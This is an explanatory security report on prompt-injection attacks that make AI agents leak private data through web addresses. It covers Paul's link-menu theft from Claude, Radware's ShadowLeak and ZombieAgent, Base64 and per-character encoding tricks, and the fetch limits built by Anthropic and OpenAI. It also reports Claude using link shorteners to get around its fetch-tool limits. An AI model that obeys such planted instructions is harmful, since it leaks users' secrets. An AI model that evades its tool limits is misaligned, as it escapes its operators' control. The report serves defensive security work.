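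*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters that software, rather than the model, enforces such a rule. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, and had a secret in its context. A user asked it to summarise a web page whose title, description, body text or link text contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server.

The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88.1%, which the paper's abstract gives as about 89%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the planted text was the cause.

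The researchers then tried several defences against the simplest form of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, every run leaked. When they told the model never to follow instructions from web content, 66.7% of runs still leaked. Tags that marked the page as untrusted data made no difference on their own, and combining them with the instruction reduced the rate to 56.7%. A list of approved domains stopped every leak. The agent still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the software blocked the requests.

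The test of the domain list was easy because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not on it. They acknowledge that a real attacker could break into an approved site or use one that redirects visitors elsewhere. OpenAI gives redirects as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites, since a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. Another defence, a filter for suspicious addresses, also let no attacks through, but it rejected any path containing "collect", the word used in the researchers' own attack, so an attacker could avoid that rule by using a different word.

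Filters that look for secrets inside an address can miss a secret split across several requests. In half of the 480 runs, the page told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each in its own request. A piece of four characters carries at most 24 bits and looks like routine technical data. At least one request reached the server in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% of the runs that sent the secret whole, so splitting made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it. The researchers tested their filters only against whole secrets, but their filter for random-looking text ignored values of ten characters or fewer, so it would have passed every four-character piece. Their figures for how much of a split secret arrived are hard to use because they show less leakage in the first three requests than in the first one alone, which is impossible under their own definition.

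The 88.1% rate is weak evidence about current commercial agents, because the researchers placed the secret in plain view, gave the model almost no other instructions and used an old, small model. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable, since they follow instructions more reliably, but the recent tests on Claude models suggest the opposite. The comparison between defences should apply to current agents better than the rate itself, because the same request would be refused whichever model wrote it.

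### What else an unrestricted fetch tool exposes

Lan and colleagues describe the hijacked agent as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the textbook example, a compiler, which is a program that translates source code, has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission names the file as the place to save the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. An agent is in a similar position when it has permission to read the lawyer's files and open web pages. An attacker who writes a hostile page has no permission to do either on her behalf, so the attacker gets the agent to do both.

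Ordinary permission checks do not catch this, because the agent has permission. Its mistake is about what the user wants. An attacker who can make a fetch tool open any address can also do more than steal data through the address.

Another risk is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make a request they could not make directly. Many companies have administration pages, databases and test systems that only machines on their own network can reach, and some of these require no password because their owners rely on the network to keep strangers out. If the fetch software runs inside that network, an injected instruction can direct it to one of those pages. The page's text then enters the model's context, and a second request can send it to the attacker. In ordinary software, an attacker has to work out how to manipulate the request. Lan and colleagues note that an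 agent needs only a plain-language description and will work out the request itself.

The danger depends on where the fetch software runs. Anthropic's own fetch tool runs outside the customer's network, so it normally can't reach the customer's internal pages. A developer who runs a fetch tool on a company machine has to block internal addresses in software. That software should check where a domain name leads, and check again after every redirect, because a public-looking address can lead to an internal one.

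Opening a link can also do harm even if no private data leaves the agent, because some links change something as soon as anyone opens them. By convention, a page request should only read data, but some sites don't follow this. A link in an email may confirm a new account, accept an invitation, approve a payment or cancel a subscription. Such links often contain a one-time code that replaces a login, so they work for a fetch tool that doesn't know the user's password. An attacker could ask a service to change the email address on the user's account, then have the hijacked agent find the confirmation message in the user's mailbox and open the link.

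A search tool that only looks things up in an index avoids both problems. The table compares an agent that can only search, using a tool that refuses addresses, with agents that have each kind of fetch tool.

| Exposure | Search only | Unrestricted fetch | Restricted fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text reaches the model | Yes, in titles, excerpts or extracts | Yes, from any page | Yes, from any page the rule allows |
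| The attacker receives private data in an address | No | Yes, at about 6 bits per character | Not as free text, unless the rule has a hole; the choice among allowed addresses can still carry a few bits |
| The search provider receives private words | Yes | Only if the agent also searches | Only if the agent also searches |
| The agent opens pages on an internal network | No | Yes, if the software runs inside that network | Only if the rule allows the address |
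| The agent opens a link that changes something | No | Yes | Only if the rule allows the address, and not if the tool reads only stored copies |

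## Opening only addresses already given in the conversation

Since its release in September 2025, Anthropic's fetch tool has opened only addresses that the user gave or that approved tools returned. This stops a hijacked model from leaking private data by writing it into an address and opening that address. In July 2026 a researcher got personal details out of Claude without breaking this rule, and Anthropic then tightened the rule.

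### How the check works

The software around the model runs the check each time the model requests a page. As Anthropic describes it, the check amounts to three steps:

1. Collect every address in the user's messages, in the results of client-side tools (tools that run in the developer's own program), and in the results of earlier searches and fetches.
2. Compare the requested address with that collection.
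3. If the address is there, fetch the page. If it isn't, return an error and contact nobody.

The model's own writing doesn't count as a source. If it did, a hijacked model could mention an address in its answer and then open it. Anthropic also excludes addresses that come from tools running code on its servers, presumably because the model writes that code and could make it print any address.

In the lawyer's case, the hostile commentary can add the attacker's address to the collection only up to the equals sign. The attacker couldn't have written the completed address without knowing the price, and the lawyer had no reason to write it, so it doesn't appear in any permitted place. The software therefore refuses the request, and the attacker's server receives nothing.

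This works only if the software compares the whole address. If it accepted any address that began with a permitted one, the model could add the price at the end. In *Claude API*, Willison (2025) describes testing the consumer version of Claude against a site that records incoming requests. Claude could open an address he had typed but not one it had constructed, and he presumed the software required an exact match.

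Even if clever rewording on a hostile page changes the model's judgement, it can't add the completed address to the collection.

### Limits on length, number and domain

Anthropic's tool has three further limits, and the developer has to set two of them.

Addresses have a fixed limit of 250 characters. This limit adds little to the rule that the model can open only addresses already given in the conversation, which already stops it from writing addresses freely.

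A developer can also cap the number of fetches with a setting called `max_uses`. Once the model reaches the cap, further fetch attempts return an error. Anthropic sets no default cap. The cap applies separately to each request that the developer's program sends to Claude, so a long conversation can include many more fetches than the cap.

Domain lists are the strongest of the three. In each request, the developer can give the tool a list of domains it may open or a list of domains it may not, but not both. An entry for `example.com` also covers subdomains such as `docs.example.com`, and a developer can narrow an entry to part of a site, such as `example.com/blog`. Covering subdomains is risky when a hosting service gives each customer one, because allowing the service's domain allows every customer's site. Anthropic also warns about lookalike domains, such as a version of amazon.com spelled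 with a Cyrillic "а", and recommends using only ASCII characters in the lists.

Willison thought a list of allowed domains was much stronger protection than the conversation rule, as long as nobody could use a listed domain to send data out. He thought that was tricky to ensure. A month later, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described a theft that used Anthropic's file-upload service, which Claude could reach from the environment where it runs code.

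A model may also work around such limits without being attacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found as minimal.

### Who can write a permitted address

How well the conversation rule protects against attack depends on which sources it permits, because an attacker who can write to one of them can get an address approved.

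Even the user's messages, which look like the safest source of addresses, can contain links from strangers. In Anthropic's programming interface, a "user message" is just the part of a request that the developer's program labels as the user's. Willison pointed out when the tool came out that programs often paste untrusted text there. A customer-service program might insert a stranger's email and ask Claude to draft a reply, and every link in the email would then count as an address from the user.

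A stranger can sometimes write the user's message in the chat app too. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how an attacker could buy a Google ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address but sent people who clicked it to a link that opened Claude with a prompt already filled in. According to SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data*, the prompt contained hidden instructions. That attack took data out through the file-upload service, so it didn't need the fetch tool, but a pre-filled prompt could presumably also place an address in the user's message.

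Client-side tools are often more exposed. If a developer connects Claude to a mailbox, anyone who can email the user can write to a permitted source. The rule also lets a hijacked agent open any confirmation link in the mailbox, because the link appears in a tool result.

A client-side tool could also undo the rule if it returns text the model wrote. For example, a developer might give the agent a notebook to write in and read back. A hijacked model could write a complete address containing private data into a note. When it read the note, the address would appear in a tool result, so the rule would allow it. Developers therefore need to check what each tool can return, as well as which outside sources it reads.

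Search results are harder to abuse. Site owners choose their own addresses, but an attacker has to publish a page before the agent searches, get it into the search index, and make it match the query.

Fetched pages gave an attacker the most control. Until July 2026, Claude could open any link on a page it had already opened. The page's owner wrote those links, and the owner's server could generate new ones for each request.

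These writers can't put a secret they don't know into an address, but they can write one address for each value the secret might have and let the model choose which to open. An attacker who wants to know whether the lawyer's client would accept less than $40 million needs only two links. The model opens one if the answer is yes and the other if it is no, and the attacker checks the server log to see which was opened.

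### Paul's menu of links

Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, applied this idea to the Claude assistant at claude.ai. Each day, Anthropic's software condenses recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user and adds them to every new conversation. The model can also search the user's full history with the `conversation_search` tool. The model therefore has access to private data in an ordinary chat, and Paul wanted an attack that worked there without code execution, experimental settings or unusual connections to other services.

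Paul first set up a web server that recorded every request, and asked Claude to open an address on it ending in his name. The tool rejected the address. Paul had seen Claude move from page to page on other sites, so he looked for the difference and found that the tool accepted addresses from the user's message, search results, or links in pages it had already fetched.

He then built a page with 26 links, one for each letter of the alphabet, and asked Claude to go to the first letter of his name. The server recorded a request for `/a`. Next he had the server create further pages as needed, so that `/a` linked to `/aa`, `/ab` and so on, and added a hyphen to separate the parts of a name. When he asked Claude to spell out his name, the requested paths grew one character at a time, reaching `/ayush-paul` after ten choices.

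All of these requests passed the check because each address was a link on the previous page, but the links Claude chose still spelled out an address.

So far Paul had openly asked Claude to take part. A thief would have to persuade Claude through a web page, which took more work. Simple injections were unreliable, and a story about a loyalty scheme seemed too contrived to fool Claude. Paul then disguised the menu as a security check protecting a coffee shop's website. He modeled it on Cloudflare, a company that shields many sites from automated traffic, and added a false notice that AI assistants had to identify their users before entering. The site showed this page only to Claude.

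Claude gave the site Paul's full name, employer and home city, and nothing in the conversation revealed this to the user. The blogger dyb writes in *The Read-Only Lie* that Paul had never told Claude the city, and that Claude inferred it from the name of a hackathon Paul had attended in high school. Deleting a fact from the assistant's memory may therefore not protect it if the model can infer it from what remains.

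Paul attacked his own account with a story he had refined by trial and error. His result proves that an attack by this route could work, but it doesn't show how often the story would have deceived Claude with other users.

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) reports that the lab repeated the attack on a test agent it had built. Each page offered 37 links, one for each letter, each digit and the hyphen, and the lab obtained an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to an online service. The lab had instructed the agent to do what web pages asked, so the test doesn't show how well commercial models resist the attack. It does show that the method works for arbitrary strings as well as names. Each character took one or two seconds, so a 40-character key would take about a minute.

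### How much a choice of link reveals

When a model chooses one of *N* links, the choice can carry at most log₂ *N* bits. After *k* choices there are *N*ᵏ possible paths, so the attacker learns at most

log₂(*N*ᵏ) = *k* × log₂(*N*) bits.

With 26 links, each choice carries at most 4.7 bits, so ten choices carry at most about 47, enough to spell any ten-letter name. The actual amount is usually lower because names aren't random strings. After a "q", for example, the next letter is nearly always "u", so the attacker learns little from seeing the model choose it.

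dyb estimates the size of Paul's whole theft in this way. With the hyphen there were 27 links per page, or 4.75 bits per choice, and the name, employer and city came to roughly 30 characters. That makes about 143 bits.

When the model must choose from a menu of 26 links, one request can carry less than 5 bits instead of about 1,320. The conversation rule therefore made stealing a long document slow even before Anthropic tightened the rule, since sending 1,320 bits would have taken 281 choices. It protected short secrets much less. The lawyer's price has at most nine digits, so nine choices from a menu of ten links, one for each digit, would be enough to send it.

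The formula also shows how much a cap on fetches helps. A lower cap leaves an attacker fewer choices, so the number of links they have to put on each page rises very quickly. The table gives the number needed to send any ten-letter name.

| Choices the model makes | Links needed on each page |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 676 |
| 2 | About 11.9 million |
| 1 | About 141 trillion |

Opening the first menu uses one fetch, so a cap of five leaves four choices. With 26 links per page, the attacker gets four letters. To get all ten, the attacker would need about 3,450 links on each page. A developer can cut off pages that long with another setting, `max_content_tokens`.

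Even quite strict settings would not have kept the lawyer's price secret. Suppose the developer allows five fetches and 2,500 tokens per page, about the length of an average web page. If each link takes ten tokens, a page can hold 250 links, and four choices among 250 links carry almost 32 bits, more than the 30 needed to encode the price.

The 250-character limit on addresses doesn't help here. Paul's addresses grew by one letter per request, but the server could instead have given each link a short random label and kept a private record of what each label meant.

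dyb proposes a detector that would look for rapid requests to one site, with each address one character longer than the last. It would have caught Paul's version, but an attacker who knew about it could defeat it with the same trick of relabeling the links. dyb also expects false alarms, because people reading multi-page documentation make requests in much the same pattern.

Security researchers call a route like this a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. dyb argues that Anthropic had checked the wrong property. The fetch tool was "read-only" in that it could request pages but couldn't submit forms, but a site's owner could still learn something from which page it requested.

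### The fix and the products it covers

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no bounty. It then stopped the fetch tool from opening links found in pages it had fetched. Willison reported this change on 15 July 2026, six days after Paul published his account. *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille* (Baba Aissa, 2026), published on the French news site Numerama, also reported the fix.

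With the fix, Claude can still open the attacker's first page if the user supplies its address or a search returns it. But the links on that page are no longer permitted addresses, so Claude can't send the attacker an answer by choosing which one to open. The fix also stops Claude from following harmless links, which makes research less convenient.

As a less drastic alternative, dyb suggests allowing link following only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would protect a user whose agent found the hostile site through a search, but not one who pasted the attacker's link into the chat, because pasting the link names the site. Tencent Zhuque Lab expects attackers to spread such links by email, chat and social media, so this gap could matter a great deal.

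Paul demonstrated the flaw on claude.ai, where the fix is clearest. He did not attack Claude Code, whose fetch tool works differently. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's programming interface can't assume that the change on claude.ai also applies to their agents. The June 2026 edition of the documentation lists earlier fetch results among the permitted sources, but that edition predates the fix.

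A developer can test whether the agent follows links by putting up a page containing one link, giving the agent the page's address, and asking it to open the link. If the server log shows a request for the linked page, the agent can still follow links. In that case, a list of allowed domains is the most direct protection, as long as strangers can't publish pages on those domains or read their logs.

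### What an attacker could still do through search results

Without link following, an attacker needs another source of permitted addresses, such as a list of links in a pasted email. The model could open those links in an order that spells out a secret. The attacker would need a separate link for each letter in each position, because Anthropic's tool sometimes returns a saved copy of a page it has already fetched, so a repeated request might never reach the server. A ten-letter name would require 260 links in one email. A careful user might notice so many links, but they would go unnoticed if a program pasted in emails automatically.

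If the attacker can't write to the user's messages or the client-side tools, only search results remain. The attacker would have to meet several conditions:

- Hostile text has to reach the model and persuade it to take part.
- The attacker needs a set of pages in the search index before the attack begins.
- The model's queries have to bring up the particular page that stands for each part of the secret.
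- The fetch tool has to contact the live site, and the attacker has to be able to read that site's log.

The formula stays the same, except that *N* is now the number of the attacker's pages that the model can bring up by searching. The model can change its query between choices, so *N* can exceed the ten or so results on one list. With 26 suitable pages, each search followed by a fetch could still carry 4.7 bits.

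This is much harder than building a menu of links. The server can't create pages during the attack, because a search company has to find and index them first, and it may leave out pages that are nearly empty or nearly identical. Each choice also needs two tool calls instead of one, and the pages stay in a public index where the search company can find and remove them.

An attacker who already controls a large, ordinary website could skip most of that work. If the site is a shop or forum with 10,000 indexed pages, and the model can find each one through a search, each choice of page can carry up to 13.3 bits. Four choices could carry up to 53 bits, more than Paul got from ten clicks. The pages could be harmless and have been in the index for years.

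## Opening only addresses already known to a public index

In January 2026, OpenAI described a different limit for ChatGPT in a post and a longer paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Anthropic's software checks whether an address has appeared in the conversation, while OpenAI's checks whether the address was already public independently of the conversation. Both block an address into which a hijacked model has written the lawyer's price, but many other addresses pass one check and fail the other, and an attacker has to prepare differently for each.

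### How the check works

OpenAI runs a crawler that discovers addresses by scanning public pages, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's records. If it is, the page or image loads. Otherwise, the software either directs the agent to try a different website or displays the address to the user with a warning that it may include information from the conversation.

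The match has to be exact for the same reason as in Anthropic's rule. The crawler has probably recorded the address of the regulator's merger notice, so the lawyer's agent can open it, but the crawler has never recorded that address with the client's price added at the end.

ChatGPT also seems to make an exception for links that the user types into a message. Johann Rehberger, who has reported flaws of this kind to OpenAI since 2023, reviewed the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. As he understands it, such a link counts as safe for the rest of that chat.

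OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI said it covered navigations and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and searches and navigations in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources before it writes a report. Including searches makes sense because a query also sends the model's words to another company. But a query isn't an address that a crawler could have recorded, and the post doesn't explain how the software checks queries. It describes the aim more broadly, as detecting when information from the conversation would reach a third party.

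### What an old address proves

OpenAI infers that an address is much less likely to contain a user's private data if it became public independently of any user's conversation. The inference holds for the lawyer's price. Because the price was never public, a crawler that reads only public pages can't have recorded an address that identifies it as her client's.

The crawler must work independently of the agents. If it also recorded the addresses that agents tried to open, an address refused to a hijacked agent could enter the index, and a second attempt to open it would succeed.

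Even with an independent crawler, the agent's choice of which address to open can reveal private data, although the text of the address was written before the conversation. Suppose an attacker wants a user's four-digit code and publishes 10,000 pages in advance, one for each possible code. When the agent opens the page that matches the user's code, the attacker learns the code.

Public addresses can also contain secrets. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, collected 6,094,475 addresses from security scanners, web archives and sites where people paste text. Their software flagged 12,331 (about 0.2%) as potential leaks. These included 26 live password-reset links and 12 open sessions for signing contracts. The rate may not hold for the web as a whole, because the team searched for addresses on sites that handle logins, payments and documents. Manual checks of most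 categories found that 10% to 15% of the flagged addresses were false alarms.

People often don't know that these links are public. Ramadan and colleagues note that email providers and company security systems often forward suspicious links to scanners automatically, and the scanners may then list them in public reports. If OpenAI's crawler read such a report, the index rule would let an agent open the user's own reset link. An attacker would learn only what was already public from the address, but opening it could still change something on the user's account.

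### The first url_safe check

OpenAI tried narrower fixes before adopting the index rule. In early 2023 Rehberger reported that a planted instruction could make ChatGPT send private data to an outsider without the user clicking anything, by displaying an image whose address contained the data. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme then and, according to Embrace The Red, showed little interest in fixing the problem. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat in May 2023 by restricting which sites the user's browser would load images from.

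In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check called `url_safe`. It didn't publish the criteria, so outsiders had to work them out by testing. *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, by the security company Imperva, reports that `url_safe` mostly checked whether the requested string appeared anywhere in the text the user had supplied. This was an early conversation rule, and a loose one, because the string didn't have to be a complete address.

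Imperva described three ways around this check. In one, an attacker plants a fixed address for each character and has ChatGPT display an image from each in turn, so that the order of the requests spells out a password. In another, the attacker plants a single long address ending in all the digits and letters, and has the model cut it off at the character to be sent. The shortened address passes because it still appears in the supplied text. Paul later used a similar menu of letters against Claude.

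In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) applied it to ChatGPT's page-opening tool. He hid a request in a long piece of code that a user might paste into the chat. The request listed an address for each age range and told ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user's age. For longer secrets, such as a postal code, he also used shortened addresses.

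He met two obstacles that matter for later proposals. ChatGPT didn't open the same address twice, probably because it kept a copy of the first response, so a postal code with a repeated digit would have arrived incomplete. He got around this by giving each position in the code its own address. ChatGPT also opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited the theft to ten characters each time. He reported the attack to OpenAI through its bounty platform, which classed it as not applicable.

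### Trusted sites that led elsewhere

The early check also exempted some domains. Imperva found that it accepted any subdomain of google.com and any address on openai.com, and pointed out that a redirect on an exempt site could bypass the check.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* reports that ChatGPT's url_safe check always accepted links from bing.com. Bing wraps each search result in a bing.com address that forwards the visitor to the site, so anyone who gets a page into Bing also gets a bing.com link that leads to it. Tenable used such links to make ChatGPT load images from sites the check would otherwise have blocked. Each wrapped link leads to one fixed page, so an attacker leaking data this way would presumably need a separate page for every letter. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, asked for updates five times after OpenAI's last reply, and published its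 advisory while the flaw was still unfixed.

An attacker may not need a redirect if the trusted domain lets customers store files. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes an attack through windows.net, a domain Microsoft uses for its cloud storage service. Rehberger opened a storage account there, had ChatGPT write the user's recent chat history into the address of an image on it, and read the history in the account's log. This leaked whole passages at once instead of single letters. He found a second trusted domain, apache.org, where he could also inspect the logs. He had reported bypasses of this kind in October 2024, and some still worked when he published in 2025.

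OpenAI rejected lists of trusted sites partly because of redirects and partly because a strict list would show people so many warnings that they would start to click through them.

The index rule handles redirects better than a list of approved domains because it approves individual addresses. Some sites forward visitors to any destination written into the address. An attacker could try to use such a site to obtain the lawyer's price, but the full address would contain the price, so it wouldn't be in the index and the agent couldn't open it. An indexed address can still redirect to the attacker's server, but the model can't add anything to the address, so the attacker learns only that the agent opened it.

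### ShadowLeak and the ban on altered addresses

Rehberger also found that OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps lacked the early check. In 2025, the security company Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that OpenAI's Deep Research could open.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that began with an email to someone who had connected Deep Research to a Gmail account. The email looked like a routine message about a company restructuring, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and add them to the web address of a supposed staff directory, which was Radware's server. The user only had to request a report on the day's emails for the attack to work.

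At first, the model flagged the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware then named the exact browser tool to use and told the agent to retry after failures and to convert the personal details into Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits. The email presented the conversion as a security measure. The software beneath the model therefore received a request containing only a harmless-looking string.

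Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI later reprinted what appears to be the same email as an example of social engineering, and put the rate at 50%. Radware had several versions of the email, which might explain the difference. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network would not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that Radware had not seen anyone exploit it outside its own tests.

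After the fix, ChatGPT opened addresses only if it could use them exactly as supplied, and it refused to add anything to them even when told to. This prevented it from adding the Base64 string to an address.

### ZombieAgent and the move to an index

On 26 September 2025, Radware reported a way around the new restriction. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email supplies a complete address for every letter and digit, and one for a space. The agent finds something private in the mailbox and opens the addresses that spell it out, one after another. It never changes an address, so the ban on altered addresses doesn't apply.

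Requests can arrive out of order, which would scramble the secret, so Radware made a separate set of addresses for each position. One address meant "a in first place" and another meant "a in second place". A ten-character secret made of letters and digits needs 360 addresses, all in one email that the user may never read.

OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from opening addresses stored in its memory. Radware got around this by planting an instruction in that memory to read the attacker's email before answering any message. The memory contained no address to block, and the email supplied the addresses each time.

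OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news article from January 2026, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user gave it in the chat. The addresses in Radware's email were new and used only for the attack, so they would normally fail both tests.

Embrace The Red dates the improved `url_safe` check to about August 2025, but links from emails still worked in December, possibly because the new check didn't cover them at first. Rehberger considers such gaps the last practical risk, since some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check or may not use it in a new feature.

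### Spelling with ordinary pages

An attacker can still extract data by having the agent choose among pages that are already in the index, which Rehberger says OpenAI's paper acknowledges. Anyone with a fair-sized blog probably has 36 indexed posts, enough for one per letter and digit. A hostile page can contain instructions that the post about sourdough means "a" and the post about bicycles means "b". If the agent spells out a secret by opening the posts, the blog's owner can read it from the order of the visits.

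With 36 pages, each visit carries up to about 5.2 bits, so six visits could carry the 30 bits needed for the lawyer's price. Rehberger adds that an attacker could use thousands of addresses. With 4,096, each visit carries up to 12 bits, so three visits are enough.

Anthropic's tightened rule makes this harder, because the model has to find each page through a search before opening it. OpenAI's index rule doesn't require a search, so the hostile page can list the addresses or give the model a pattern for constructing them. The rule allows any address the crawler has already seen, no matter who wrote it.

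### One visit per address

Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. The software could refuse the second visit, or save the first response for a few minutes and show the model that copy, so the second request never reaches the site. He acknowledges that some data would still get out. The amount depends on whether the attacker can see the order of the visits.

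If the order is visible, the model has 36 choices for the first visit, 35 for the second, and so on. The number of possible sequences that use every page is

36 × 35 × 34 × … × 1 = 36!

and the attacker learns at most log₂(36!), or about 138 bits. Letting the model stop early adds less than two bits.

If the agent opens many pages at once and the requests arrive in no meaningful order, the attacker might see only which pages the agent visited. Each of the 36 pages was either visited or not, which allows 2³⁶ possible sets, so the attacker learns at most 36 bits.

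Without the limit, 27 visits to the same 36 pages could carry about 138 bits, the maximum under the limit. The limit would therefore stop an attacker from copying out a long document with a small set of pages, but it wouldn't protect the lawyer's price. The model could write the price as a 30-digit binary number, assign a page to each digit, and open only the pages that stand for a 1. That takes about 15 visits on average, in any order and with no repeats.

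This requires the model to encode the number correctly. Schwartzman found in 2024 that ChatGPT made mistakes with a simpler code, so he had it run a short program to work out which addresses to open. An agent that can run code could do the same.

The ban on repeat visits also becomes less effective as an attacker gets more pages indexed, so it hinders someone with a small blog much more than someone with a large site. With 360 indexed pages, an attacker can assign a different page to each character in each of ten positions, as Radware did, and never need to repeat one. With 1,000 pages, the ban reduces the information ten visits can carry by less than a tenth of a bit, out of nearly 100 bits.

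### How reliably the order arrives

The figure of 138 bits assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and every request arrives in order. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, measured how far real agents fall short of this. Their test page had four references, one of which suited the agent's task, and the researchers used the requests that reached their server to try to work out which one it was.

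| What the attacker observes | Correct guesses | Bits received wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Which address the agent opens | 93.8% | 3.6% |
| Whether the agent opens an address | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| How many requests it makes | 73.5% | 16.8% |
| The order of its requests | 67.9% | 20.4% |
| The delay before a request | 58.6% | 26.1% |

The order of page requests was much less reliable than the choice of pages, mainly because agents rearrange requests or send several at once. If a fifth of the bits arrive wrong at random, an attacker who corrects for the errors can keep only about 27% of the theoretical capacity, which would reduce 138 bits to about 37. This estimate is rough because the test involved only a few pages, and the errors could be worse with 36 pages. Still, it suggests that in practice the order might add little to the 36 bits from the choice of pages alone.

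The calculation for one visit per address doesn't count the delays. They were the least reliable of these five signals, but a patient attacker could use them to send a little more information.

### Choices that reveal the user's question

Liang and colleagues mainly show that an attacker can learn about a user's question from an agent's choices, without instructing the agent to steal anything. Their attack adds a link for "additional references" to an ordinary page, leading to the attacker's site, which offers references on different subjects. The agent picks the subject that suits the user's question, and the site then offers narrower ones. In the paper's example, an agent researching why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children chooses biological mechanisms and then immune response. After several such choices, the attacker can largely reconstruct the question.

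The team tested four agents with three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 questions from the StackExchange forums. They scored the results by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right concepts while penalising wrong ones. The score averaged 0.89 across the 94% of runs in which the agent made a usable series of choices. Four published defences, including filters on the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools, lowered the score by at most 0.03, because no private text ever left the agent.

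The index rule was not among those defences, but it should block much of this attack, since the attacker's server writes new pages as the agent proceeds and the crawler wouldn't have seen their addresses. An attacker limited to pages indexed in advance would have to guess the likely subjects and offer fixed menus. In the team's tests, accuracy fell from 93.8% with four options to 50% with 16, so a large fixed menu would give a less accurate picture. Still, a medical website with a page for every disease already has such a menu, and its owner learns roughly what an agent's user wants to know from the page the agent opens.

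### How the two rules compare

The table compares Anthropic's conversation rule, without link following, with OpenAI's index rule on its own.

| Address | Conversation rule | Index rule |
|---|---|---|
| A private document link that the user pastes | Opens | Asks the user or refuses, unless the software makes an exception for pasted links |
| A confirmation link in an email | Opens, if a developer's tool returned the email | Asks the user or refuses, unless the link has become public |
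| An old public page linked from a page just read | Refuses, unless it also appeared in a permitted source | Opens |
| A page published a minute ago, which the user names | Opens | Asks the user or refuses until the crawler finds it |
| A new address that contains private data | Refuses | Asks the user or refuses |

To get past the conversation rule, an attacker has to put addresses in a source that the rule accepts addresses from. If a developer's tool read the user's mailbox, an email like Radware's, with 360 new addresses, would pass because they would all appear in the tool's result. The attacker has to reach a particular user's mailbox, but the pages can be brand new and need no preparation on the public web.

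An attacker can get past the index rule only by preparing pages in advance and waiting for the crawler to record them. The rule would block Radware's fresh addresses and the pages that Paul's server created during his conversation with Claude. But once the pages are indexed, the attacker can reuse them against any number of agents and list them anywhere the model will read. If a hostile web page lists old blog posts, the index rule lets the agent open them, but Anthropic's tightened rule does not.

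A developer could require an address to pass both checks, with an exception for links the user typed. That would stop the email full of new addresses and the web page full of old ones. An attacker would need indexed pages and a way to get those pages' addresses into a trusted source, for instance by emailing the user a list of old blog posts. The agent could no longer follow links, which the index rule alone allows for public pages.

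Even then, each permitted request would reach the live site and let its owner see which page the agent had chosen. Saving responses, as Rehberger suggests, prevents only repeat requests, while OpenAI's stricter Lockdown Mode uses stored copies for the first visit too.

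## Reading stored copies instead of live pages

Under the strictest limit on page reading, the fetch tool takes text only from a store of pages that a crawler saved earlier, kept on servers the tool's operator controls. When the agent opens a page, no request goes to the original site, so the site's owner has nothing to log.

If the lawyer's agent reads the hostile commentary from such a store, the hidden text can still cause the model to write her client's lowest price into an address on the attacker's site. The software looks for a saved page under that address, finds none and returns an error. The lookup happens on the operator's own servers, so the attacker receives nothing.

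Reading stored copies also prevents the model from leaking the price through its choice of ordinary pages. The model can still choose among an attacker's 4,096 indexed blog posts, but the attacker can't see which one it reads, so each visit leaks 0 bits instead of up to 12.

### Stores and caches

Many fetch tools store copies of pages only to save time and money. This kind of cache holds pages that someone has already requested, and when a page is missing, the tool contacts the live site.

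That exception undoes the protection, because an address containing a secret is nearly always new to the cache. The software can read the regulator's notice from the cache without contacting the regulator, but the cache has no copy of a page whose address ends in the client's price, so the software requests that page from the attacker's server. That request gives the attacker the price, even though the cache might handle later requests for the same address.

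Google Cloud's *URL context* describes a tool that gives Gemini models the text of up to 20 web addresses per request. The tool looks for each page in Google's web index first, and automatically fetches the live version if the page isn't there, perhaps because it is very new. An earlier edition of the documentation said the tool did not fetch live pages at all, so a developer who relied on that as a safeguard would have lost it when Google changed the tool. The documentation's examples use addresses from the user's prompt or from search results. Google may separately restrict addresses that the model writes itself, but checking the index first doesn't restrict them.

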